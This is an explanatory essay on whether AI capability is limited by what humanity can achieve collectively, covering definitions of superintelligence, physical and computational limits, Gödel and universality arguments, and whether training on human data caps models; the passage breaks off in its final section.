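# Is machine intelligence limited by what humanity can do collectively?

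## What a ceiling on AI would be, and which humans it is measured against

A ceiling on artificial intelligence (AI) is a level of capability that AI systems cannot exceed. Some people think this ceiling is at or near what humans can do together. They argue that AI systems learn from people, that human minds are already universal (able in principle to think anything that any mind can think), or that many tasks leave little room to improve on what people already do. Others answer that the known limits on intelligence are far above what any human group can do. The answer affects what work employers will still pay people to do and how governments and firms should prepare.

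Sceptics often start from the nature of human intelligence. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that people think collectively, as scientists do when they rely on shared methods, institutions, and a language that others spent thousands of years refining. On this view, a machine that writes an essay as well as one person has matched little of human intelligence, and the idea that AI will surpass it "remains more hype than insight". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarises the opposing view that AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.

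These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one side compares AI with societies and the other with gifted individuals. An AI system could outperform any living person and still achieve less than a research field of ten thousand people.

### Three different claims

People who say that AI "has a ceiling" may mean any of the following:

- Intelligence has some limit.
- The limit lies at or near human collective capacity, which is the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people can achieve on a task with stated tools and time.
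- AI progress will stall at about that level in practice, whether or not any limit lies there.

Almost nobody disputes that intelligence has some limit, but that limit need not be near human intelligence. Kelly (2017), in an essay on what he calls the myth of a superhuman AI, infers that reason is finite from the fact that temperature, space, time and speed are, and then asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

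Speed, one of Kelly's own examples, shows that a real limit can be far above human ability. A top sprinter reaches about 12 metres per second. Nothing travels faster than light, which moves at about 300 million metres per second, some 25 million times as fast as the sprinter. An airliner at 250 metres per second is twenty times as fast as the sprinter, but light is still more than a million times faster. So knowing that a quantity is finite isn't enough to work out how close humans are to its limit. Kelly's question is a fair request for evidence, but both sides have to meet it, and anyone who puts the limit near human ability needs a reason that has something to do with humans.

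If human collective capacity did limit intelligence, it would be a principled ceiling, one that follows from what is possible, and progress would have to stop there. Progress can also stop at a practical ceiling, when money, chips, time or data run out. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report first posted in June 2026 and since revised, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that AI progress under present methods may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. They still consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least when groups of AI systems are counted, and expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power to determine the level that AI reaches.

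The price of chips has no connection to how clever people are, so a shortage of chips could halt AI progress well below human collective capacity or well above it. A halt exactly at that level would be a coincidence unless the obstacle had some link to people. Training on human writing is the obvious candidate for such a link, and Rodriguez Louro and Rodger rely on it when they warn that developers are running short of human-written text.

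### Which people, with which tools, for how long

The lowest standard in common use is a typical person. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because existing systems already exceed people in many respects. The best individual expert is a higher standard, and an earlier scale of AGI levels, which they cite, ended there.

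Groups are a higher bar still. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person in it could. In this sense, superhuman intelligence has existed for as long as organisations have, and an AI would need to be far more capable to outperform a hospital than to outperform a single doctor.

How would one test an AI system against a group? *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a procedure. Human expert teams and the AI system attempt the same tasks under the same constraints, including price caps, and the tasks come in families. For each family one computes

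m = (average AI score − average team score) ÷ (s / √n),

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. The AI passes in that family if m reaches a threshold such as 2. To count as superintelligent it has to pass in every family and also show sustained self-improvement, among other conditions.

The weakness of this test is that m measures how confident one can be that the AI is ahead, so an AI with a tiny lead can pass if there are enough tasks. Suppose the AI is ahead by one point on average and s is ten points. With 100 tasks, m is 1 and the AI fails, but with 400 tasks, m is 2 and it passes with the same one-point lead.

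Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar, defining superintelligence as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes a program like AlphaGo, which is superhuman at one board game. They judge a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through a team or through its best single member. More concretely, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For 20,000 experts, that means beating 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

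The definition needs a date, even if the date looks arbitrary, because the human standard would otherwise rise as people's tools improved. For example, Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that human skill at chess rose once anyone could practise against a superhuman engine. A group with no restriction on its tools could even match a superintelligence at anything, by first building one and then giving it the problem. Freezing the tools at 2010 prevents this only if the group has to keep to 2010 technology for the whole ten years. The actual research community started from the same technology, was free to improve it, and had large language models by 2020.

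Freezing the tools at their 2010 level also makes the standard more outdated every year. A system could beat the experts of 2010 and still be less capable than a research team of 2026 with its AI assistants. Genewein and colleagues therefore consider a second definition, "human obsolescence", which a system meets when adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. They regard this as a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people may be able to amplify their own abilities with AI for a long time. They keep the 2010 definition partly because they find the word "obsolescence" misleading, since someone would still have to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile even if people could add no cognitive work.

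Neither definition is straightforward to measure. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much quantum computers can speed up calculations. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that a computer proof checker has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it. The AI system succeeded where the efforts people had actually made had not. We don't know what 20,000 specialists could have done in ten years, because nobody has ever assembled that many to work on the problem. Evidence about human collective capacity is nearly always indirect in this way, and it is best for problems on which many able people have spent decades.

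The largest group anyone proposes measuring AI against is all of humanity. A reader of the AI Impacts page suggested the whole of human science over the last hundred years. For any single task, this is probably not so different from measuring against one research field, since most people have nothing to contribute to a given theorem, but humanity as a whole covers many more tasks.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human yardsticks have little to do with the route to superhuman capability, and that researchers should instead measure how quickly a system adapts to a new task. Its own definition still refers to humans, since it asks for a system that can adapt to exceed them at any task they can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI systems combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one domain,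 so no single scale runs upwards from human level. If that is correct, and the record of current systems suggests it is, then AI may not have a single ceiling. A ceiling could hold for predicting elections and fail for proving theorems, so any argument for a ceiling has to say which tasks it covers.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways AI could exceed people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets them out. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

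The guide's example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, because the job doesn't divide well. Work that splits into independent parts suits a collective much better.

Bostrom says a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any current collective intelligence across many very general domains. Like DeepMind, and for much the same reason, he ties his threshold to a date, in his case the early twenty-first century. He remarks that present-day humanity might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene.

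The distinction matters because most arguments for a ceiling address only one of the forms. If the argument that human minds are universal succeeds completely, no machine will ever have a thought that people could not have had themselves, given long enough. This rules out quality superintelligence in the strictest sense, but not a system that does a research field's decade of work in a month. Human collective capacity is defined over a stated time, so a machine could exceed it through speed alone. Kelly argues against enthusiasts for machine minds that all computation is equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and that in the real world time can be a matter of life and death. The same objection applies to anyone who infers a ceiling from universality.

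Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually produce the others. For instance, a fast enough system could design a better one. The three forms may therefore eventually be able to achieve the same things, even though they differ in what they can do directly. If so, a limit on quality that comes only from the design of present systems may not last.

### People who use AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole comparison. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reject a biological conception of human ability. They write that human intelligence is special because people master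 tools, and that AI is one of those tools. Advances in AI will therefore often increase what humans can do as well as what AI can do. They hold that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

The argument seems to be that it is silly to compare AI with an unaided human brain, since nobody has done serious intellectual work with one for thousands of years. If "human ability" instead means the ability of people with all their tools, then those tools include the AI, and the AI cannot get ahead of people who have it.

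The second half of this objection is true, but for a reason that has nothing to do with intelligence. A team that includes an AI system can always at least tie with it by letting it do the entire task. By the same reasoning, no car is faster than a person with a car, no matter how fast the car is. The objection changes what AI is compared with, but its second half would stay true however capable AI became, so it can't show where AI will stop improving.

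Even to tie with a machine working alone, people working with it must know when to defer to it. In chess, a strong player with an engine could for a time beat the engine alone. Later the human partners stopped adding anything, and a partner who overrules a better player makes the team worse.

The first half of the argument is a reasonable objection to loose definitions of superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to DeepMind's definition, which specifies the people, their tools and the time they have, and is coherent even if nobody can run the test.

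Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly because deployment is slow, and they say this would hold even if capabilities continued to advance rapidly. They don't present their view as a prediction that AI will stop improving. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) keeps the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves, and ends with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". People with AI are the right comparison for some purposes. An employer deciding whether to keep a team wants to know how much the team adds to what the AI system does alone, which is the gap that the human-obsolescence test measures. That gap could shrink to nothing while AI continued to improve without any sign of a ceiling.

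Narayanan and Kapoor make one claim that would amount to a ceiling if true. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. For forecasting, they argue that such teams already come close to the irreducible error, which even the most able forecaster cannot avoid because the available information does not settle the outcome. The humans in this comparison have simple tools and not the AI system itself, so measurements can show whether the AI outperforms them.

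## Limits from physics, logic and computation

Some limits apply to every mind, whatever it is made of. Genewein and colleagues list physical bounds on speed, energy and information; questions that no program can answer; and problems that take too long to solve. They add that we can rarely use such limits to determine whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. People are physical systems too, so a universal limit could stop machines from surpassing what humans can do collectively only if human groups were already close to that limit, or if people were somehow exempt from it.

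### Light, heat and information

No signal travels faster than light, so a large computer can't coordinate its parts instantly. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. But signals in brains are far slower. The fastest nerve fibres carry impulses at roughly 100 metres per second, so an impulse takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could in principle pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

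Engineers are more likely to run into limits on energy. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so nobody can tell from an output of 0 what the inputs were. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way around the limit is reversible computing, in which one can always reconstruct the inputs from the outputs.

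Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each operation uses some 250 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Conventional silicon can close only part of this gap. Ho and colleagues assume that storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times the theoretical minimum, and that a 4-bit operation requires switching 30 to 3,000 transistors. They also count leakage and the energy needed to charge wires. Moving one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Their central estimate is that standard chip technology could reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

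That is a limit on one kind of hardware. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes such limits from limits on intelligence itself, and notes that even an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.

The physical limits on processing and storing information are extremely high. Under Hans Bremermann's limit, a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits how much information fits into a region of given size and energy. For one kilogram inside a ball of ten centimetres' radius, the bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, whereas an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, or about 6 × 10¹¹ bits. Heat and materials will constrain engineers long before either bound does, and no human group is anywhere near either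 bound.

### Eight billion brains and the world's AI chips

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use about 160 gigawatts. AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, as Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

Estimating how much computing the brains do with that power is much harder. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, a count of simple arithmetic steps) would be enough to perform tasks as well as one brain, given the right software. Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Multiplying 10¹⁵ by eight billion people gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for all of humanity, and the plausible range becomes 8 × 10²²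 to 8 × 10²⁶.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar total of 17.1 million. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 20 million H100s could perform about 2 × 10²² operations per second, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chips in real use can fall short of their specifications.

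| | Operations per second | Relative to central brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion brains, low estimate | 8 × 10²² | 1/100 |
| Eight billion brains, central estimate | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Eight billion brains, high estimate | 8 × 10²⁶ | 100 |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 2 × 10²² | 1/400 |
| H100s in data centres drawing 160 gigawatts | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1/70 |
| Best conventional silicon at 160 gigawatts | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | about 90 |
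| Landauer's limit at 160 gigawatts | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | about 23,000 |

The figure for H100s at 160 gigawatts assumes 1,400 watts per chip, because a data centre draws roughly twice the power of its chips. The Landauer figure assumes that each operation erases 300 bits, the middle of the range that Ho and colleagues give for transistor switches. The Landauer and best-silicon figures are for 4-bit operations, which might need a sixteenth of the circuitry of 16-bit ones. Existing estimates put the precision of the brain's operations at about 4 bits, so the comparison with brains seems fair.

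On the central estimate, humanity's brains do about 400 times as much computing as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do, and on the low estimate only four times as much. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If it kept growing at that rate, it would overtake the low estimate in 2027, the central one in 2032 and the high one in 2037. The ten-thousand-fold range in the brain estimates therefore changes the overtaking date by only about ten years.

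Rising costs may well slow the growth of computing power, and could cap it, before machines reach the central estimate. Epoch AI associates growth of this kind with spending that rises by about 70% a year, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to about $24 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of present world output.

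For most tasks, though, the right comparison is with a smaller group than all of humanity. Under DeepMind's definition, a superintelligence would outperform a research field of perhaps 20,000 experts. On the central estimate, their brains do about as much computing as 20,000 H100s. Colossus 1, a single data centre in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 300,000, by Epoch AI's count. On the high estimate, the experts would match two million H100s, a tenth of what chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. So where AI systems still fall short of a research field, the reason is probably not a worldwide shortage of arithmetic capacity. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create, and that computers would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

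Landauer's limit also applies to brains. A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, and Carlsmith uses a limit of this kind to set an upper bound on the brain's computing. At equal power, people and machines have practically the same limit. Even if brains had already reached it, machines could still surpass them by using more power, whereas a brain cannot run on 200 watts. Ostrovsky reports that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

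### Questions with no general method, and problems that take too long

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program, a "decider", existed. One could then write a second program that gives its own text to the decider, runs for ever if the decider predicts it will stop, and stops if the decider predicts it will run for ever. The decider is wrong about this program either way, so a decider that is always right cannot exist.

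This result, known as the halting problem, rules out a method that always works, but particular cases can still be settled. In 2024 an online collaboration, including many amateurs, finished determining which of the roughly 17 trillion Turing machines (simple idealised computers) with five states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The collaborators wrote programs to settle whole families of machines, then analysed the last and hardest ones individually. An AI system could work in the same way, and the theorem gives people no advantage in doing so.

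A computer could always solve some other problems if it had enough time, but the time needed may be impractically long. One such problem is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Every known method that is sure to find it can take time that grows extremely fast with the number of cities. This applies to the worst inputs and to perfect answers. The inputs that people care about may be much easier, and a route within a few per cent of the shortest may take little computation to find. The theory also describes what happens as problems grow without limit. Ord points out that this kind of analysis no longer applies at all if one considers only inputs that would fit in the observable universe, although it remains very useful in practice.

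For example, perfect play in chess on an n × n board provably takes time that grows exponentially with n. Real chess has a fixed board, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but perfect play is still out of reach. There are around 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. If all eight billion human brains could each examine one position per operation, they would need about two trillion years, on the central estimate, to look at every position once.

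Yet a chess program on a phone can beat the world champion. Genewein and colleagues note that adding computing power to brute-force search fails even in chess, and that the gains came from more efficient search, using rules of thumb and estimates of how promising a position is. The program only has to find better moves than its opponent, who can't compute perfect play either. Chess is hard enough that both players are imperfect, but we can't infer from this how much better one can be than the other.

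Some problems are hard even to approximate. One is to satisfy as many conditions as possible in a long list, where each condition has a form like "A or B or not C" and contains three different variables that can be true or false. Choosing the values by coin flips satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably higher share, even on lists where some choice satisfies every condition. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) A superintelligence might therefore do no better than random choice on the hardest lists.

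This would be a real limit, but it would apply equally to a team of people. It also rests on an unproved assumption, and such assumptions can turn out to be false. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time needed to solve such problems, among recent AI results.

### The highest possible score

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score that covers every possible level of intelligence. In their theory an agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards, so it could be a program, a person or a whole society. The score of an agent π is

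Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

The environments are all those a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth.

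Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 5. An agent that earned 0.9 in the 3-bit environment and 0.2 in the 5-bit one would score 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. An agent that earned 0.5 and 1.0, respectively, would score about 0.094. The second agent has the higher unweighted average, but the first scores higher because the simpler environment counts four times as much.

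Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation, it drops the programs that would have produced a different one. It then works out how much reward each possible plan would earn across the remaining programs, takes the first step of the best plan, and repeats.

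The predictor inside AIXI learns very quickly. Suppose it predicts a series of yes-or-no events by assigning each a probability, and the process that generates them takes K bits to describe. The squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones have an expected sum of at most about 0.35 × K, even over an infinite series. For a process that takes a thousand bits to describe, that limit is about 350.

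Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to know which programs will eventually produce an output, and that would require solving the halting problem. Computable approximations exist, and Genewein and colleagues say they are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

By definition, AIXI scores at least as high as all of humanity acting as one agent. An ordinary computer program can follow a finite table of AIXI's choices up to some step, and a large enough table comes as close to AIXI's score as one likes. So unless humanity already has the maximum score, some program scores higher, and on this measure humanity's collective capacity does not limit machines in principle.

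The proof doesn't show how to find such a program, or whether it would fit in the universe. Nobody can compute AIXI's score or humanity's, so the gap between them could be any size. Even the ranking of two agents can depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and a contrived enough language can put almost any agent near the top.

Genewein and colleagues accept that averaging over all computable worlds is open to objection, since people care about only one of them. They add that AIXI in its original form can't represent itself as part of the world it acts in. A maximum score also doesn't mean unlimited power. Ord observes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.

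### Gödel's theorems and the human mathematician

The limits above apply to people as much as to machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that one of the logical limits does not apply to people, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Gödel constructed a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system proved G, then G would be false, and a simple calculation could expose the error. A consistent system therefore never proves G, which makes G true. Gödel's second theorem adds that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

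Lucas argues that no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician. He supposes that some machine, and therefore some formal system F, can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that the mathematician can. Gödel's construction produces a statement G that F cannot prove, but the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. The same argument applies to any machine. Penrose goes further and suggests that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate, perhaps connected with the collapse of the quantum wave function.

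Most logicians reject the argument, usually at the step where the mathematician sees that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and there is no reason to think anyone could know this about a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician can do. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

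Penrose tried to repair this step by arguing that we know our own mathematical reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that any reasoner, machine or not, that is certain of its own soundness will contradict itself. If he is right, the contradiction comes from assuming that certainty, so it doesn't show whether minds are machines.

C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas more simply with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone but Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make them better thinkers than Lucas. An AI system also isn't confined to one formal system. It can add the Gödel sentence G to its axioms, guess, test its guesses and make mistakes, as mathematicians do.

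Even if the argument worked, it would only show that for each machine there is some statement of arithmetic that people can establish and the machine can't. This would have no bearing on designing a drug or running a company. Even in mathematics, recent evidence suggests that people don't have the advantage. The AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is available in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so it fits inside a fixed formal system. Mathematicians had not found a proof, even though they were free to use any reasoning they liked.

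### Could people understand anything a machine could?

David Deutsch, a physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, gives people a special place for nearly the opposite reason. Penrose denies that thinking is computation, while Deutsch's case depends on it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including any kind of thinking.
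2. Understanding something means having a good explanation of it, and creating explanations is a form of computation.
3. People can create any explanation that any mind can create. If they couldn't, part of nature would be permanently inexplicable to them, and Deutsch thinks that believing in such a part is no better than believing in the supernatural.
4. People can make up for limited speed and memory with tools such as writing and computers.

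It would follow that a machine could think faster or remember more than people, but could never understand something that people could not.

The first premise, that all thinking is computation, implies that a computer can in principle do any thinking that people can, and Deutsch accepts this. The third premise is the doubtful one, and the universality of computers doesn't establish it. A home computer from the 1980s is also universal, given unlimited memory, but it does nothing useful without the right program. A person with a pencil could carry out every step of an AI system's calculation and still not understand the answer. This leaves open whether people could always find an explanation later.

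There is some evidence that people could understand any subject. They understand quantum mechanics, which is very far from anything their ancestors evolved to deal with, and nobody can point to a subject that has proved permanently beyond human understanding. However, it isn't clear how we would recognise such a subject, since it would presumably look like an ordinary unsolved problem.

Even if Deutsch is entirely right, machines and people could still differ enormously in speed and memory. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's response takes around 100 trillion calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, without mistakes, they would need about three and a half hours to produce a single response and about 400 million years to train a leading model. Brains do far more than one calculation per second internally, but nobody can make a brain run an arbitrary program at its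 full speed.

Speed matters most when each step depends on the one before. Suppose people have to do a fraction s of a job in sequence and can divide the rest perfectly among n workers. The job takes s + (1 − s)/n of the time one person would need. If s is a tenth, even a billion people can't finish more than ten times as fast as one person. A mind that works k times as fast as a person shortens the whole job by a factor of k, including the part that can't be divided.

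If a problem needs thirty years of human thinking in which each step depends on the one before, no group of people could solve it in ten years, however large the group. A machine no cleverer than the group's members but ten times as fast would solve it in three years, if it didn't have to wait for experiments.

More memory might have a similar effect. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about two billion words in fifty years. A group can read far more, but each member knows only part of it and has to tell the others. A machine that held all of it could compare two facts that no two members had thought to discuss.

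Deutsch answers that people can extend their own minds with the same technology. They may, but they would need a connection between brain and computer much faster than reading and typing. Until someone builds one, a machine could outperform every human group in the time available, even if people could eventually understand everything it worked out.

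## Whether learning from human data caps what AI can do

Language models learn mostly from people. Developers first train a "base model" to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then adjust it with examples and ratings from people. If everything a model learns comes from people, it seems that it can't know more than they put in. Unlike the limits from physics and logic, this one would clearly depend on human ability.

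### Processing cannot add facts

Information theory has a precise version of this argument. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much learning B reduces one's uncertainty about A. Suppose the world W influences a body of human text X, and a developer computes a model Y from X alone. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

However cleverly the developer processes the text, the model can't contain more information about the world than the text does.

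For example, suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight and a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports the result. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the flip, out of a possible 1 bit. Nobody who has only this report can identify the result more than 90% of the time, and a bigger computer doesn't help. Two more independent, equally accurate witnesses would raise that limit to 97%.

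The inequality is undisputed, but people disagree about what follows from it. It compares a model with everything people have written, which is far more than any one person has read, so it gives no reason to expect a ceiling at the level of an individual. Whether it implies a ceiling at the level of humanity depends on whether text contains only what people understand.

### A theorem about human supervision

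Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues for a limit called "Human-Bounded Intelligence". A learner tries to predict a correct answer but sees only a human signal, such as a label or a rating. Let R*(f) be the average error of a predictor f when one compares it with the correct answers, and R_H(f) its average error when one compares it with the human signals. Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

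1. All the information about the correct answers that is available in training comes through the human signals.
2. With enough data, training finds a predictor with the lowest possible R_H.
3. Every predictor with the lowest possible R_H has a true error R* at least γ above the minimum, where γ is greater than zero.

It concludes that the learner's true error stays at least γ above the minimum, however much data and computing power it has.

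Assumption 3 already contains this error floor. Training finds a predictor that best fits the human signals, and the assumption is that every such predictor is worse than the best possible one by at least γ. The argument therefore depends on when Assumption 3 holds. It would hold if raters consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, because the model that best predicted their ratings would also score confident answers higher.

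Rodriguez Dominguez lists rater noise as one of three sources of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the meaning lost when people put things into words. But with enough data, simple random mistakes produce no floor. Suppose raters answer yes-or-no questions and get 30% of them wrong at random. A predictor with true error e then disagrees with the raters on a share 0.3 + 0.4e of the questions. This share is smallest when e is zero, so the predictor that best fits the raters' answers makes no mistakes.

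The paper also uses the data-processing inequality to derive a floor on the learner's error. If the human signals carry less information than the best possible performance requires, the learner can't reach that performance. This seems right, but the learner could fall short of it and still be far better than people. If people got 30% of questions wrong and the floor were 5%, a model could make a sixth as many mistakes as they do.

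Assumption 1 excludes any feedback that doesn't pass through human judgement, such as the results of proof checkers, program tests, games or experiments. Rodriguez Dominguez accepts this, and shows that the floor disappears if the added feedback is enough to determine the correct answers. Developers now routinely train models with such feedback, so the theorem doesn't describe how they build the most capable systems.

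The paper's experiments give the theorem little support. In the main one, three small language models learned from 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers to predict which answer people preferred, and were then tested on 300 other pairs. They were right 40% to 44% of the time, or 44% to 47% when Rodriguez Dominguez mixed in scores from another small language model. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so reversing the models' choices would have made them more accurate, and mixing in pure noise might have too. The largest model's accuracy rose from 35% with 2,000 training pairs to 46% with 16,000, which doesn't look like a floor on error. The test also counted human preferences as the correct answers, so it couldn't have revealed a gap between human judgement and the truth.

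Another test involved picking the correct solution to school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 70% with scores learned from people and 100% with a score that recorded whether each solution was correct. The 100% was guaranteed, because that score already contained the answer.

### Averaging away individual mistakes

A model can outperform the people it learned from if they make different mistakes. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 92% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least six of them are wrong on the same question. If all eleven had learned the same errors from the same textbook, the majority would be no better than one judge.

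A language model can take a kind of majority vote by choosing the most likely continuation. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a chess position, while the other 60% are split among a dozen different mistakes. A model that imitates them faithfully plays the best move 40% of the time. But developers can lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours likely options. When the temperature is near zero, the model plays the best move almost every time.

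Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, demonstrated this with small models trained only on games between players below a certain rating on the chess site Lichess. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. The likely reason is that stronger players' moves vary less. A 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one.

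The gain came mainly from a few positions where voting prevented a serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing such errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

Averaging many people's judgments, as a vote does, can make a model more capable than every individual it learned from. It need not make the model more capable than a well-organised team, because human collective capacity already includes anything a group could achieve by voting.

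*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two further ways a model can surpass its sources: skill selection, which means answering each question as the relevant specialist would, and skill generalisation, which means combining what different specialists know. For instance, if one paper reports that a compound blocks an enzyme and another that the enzyme drives a disease, a model trained on both could suggest the compound as a treatment, as could a chemist and a doctor if they talked to each other.

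### Predicting what the writer could not

People often write down things they don't understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets night after night in the late 1500s but never discovered the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later used the records to work out that planets move in ellipses.

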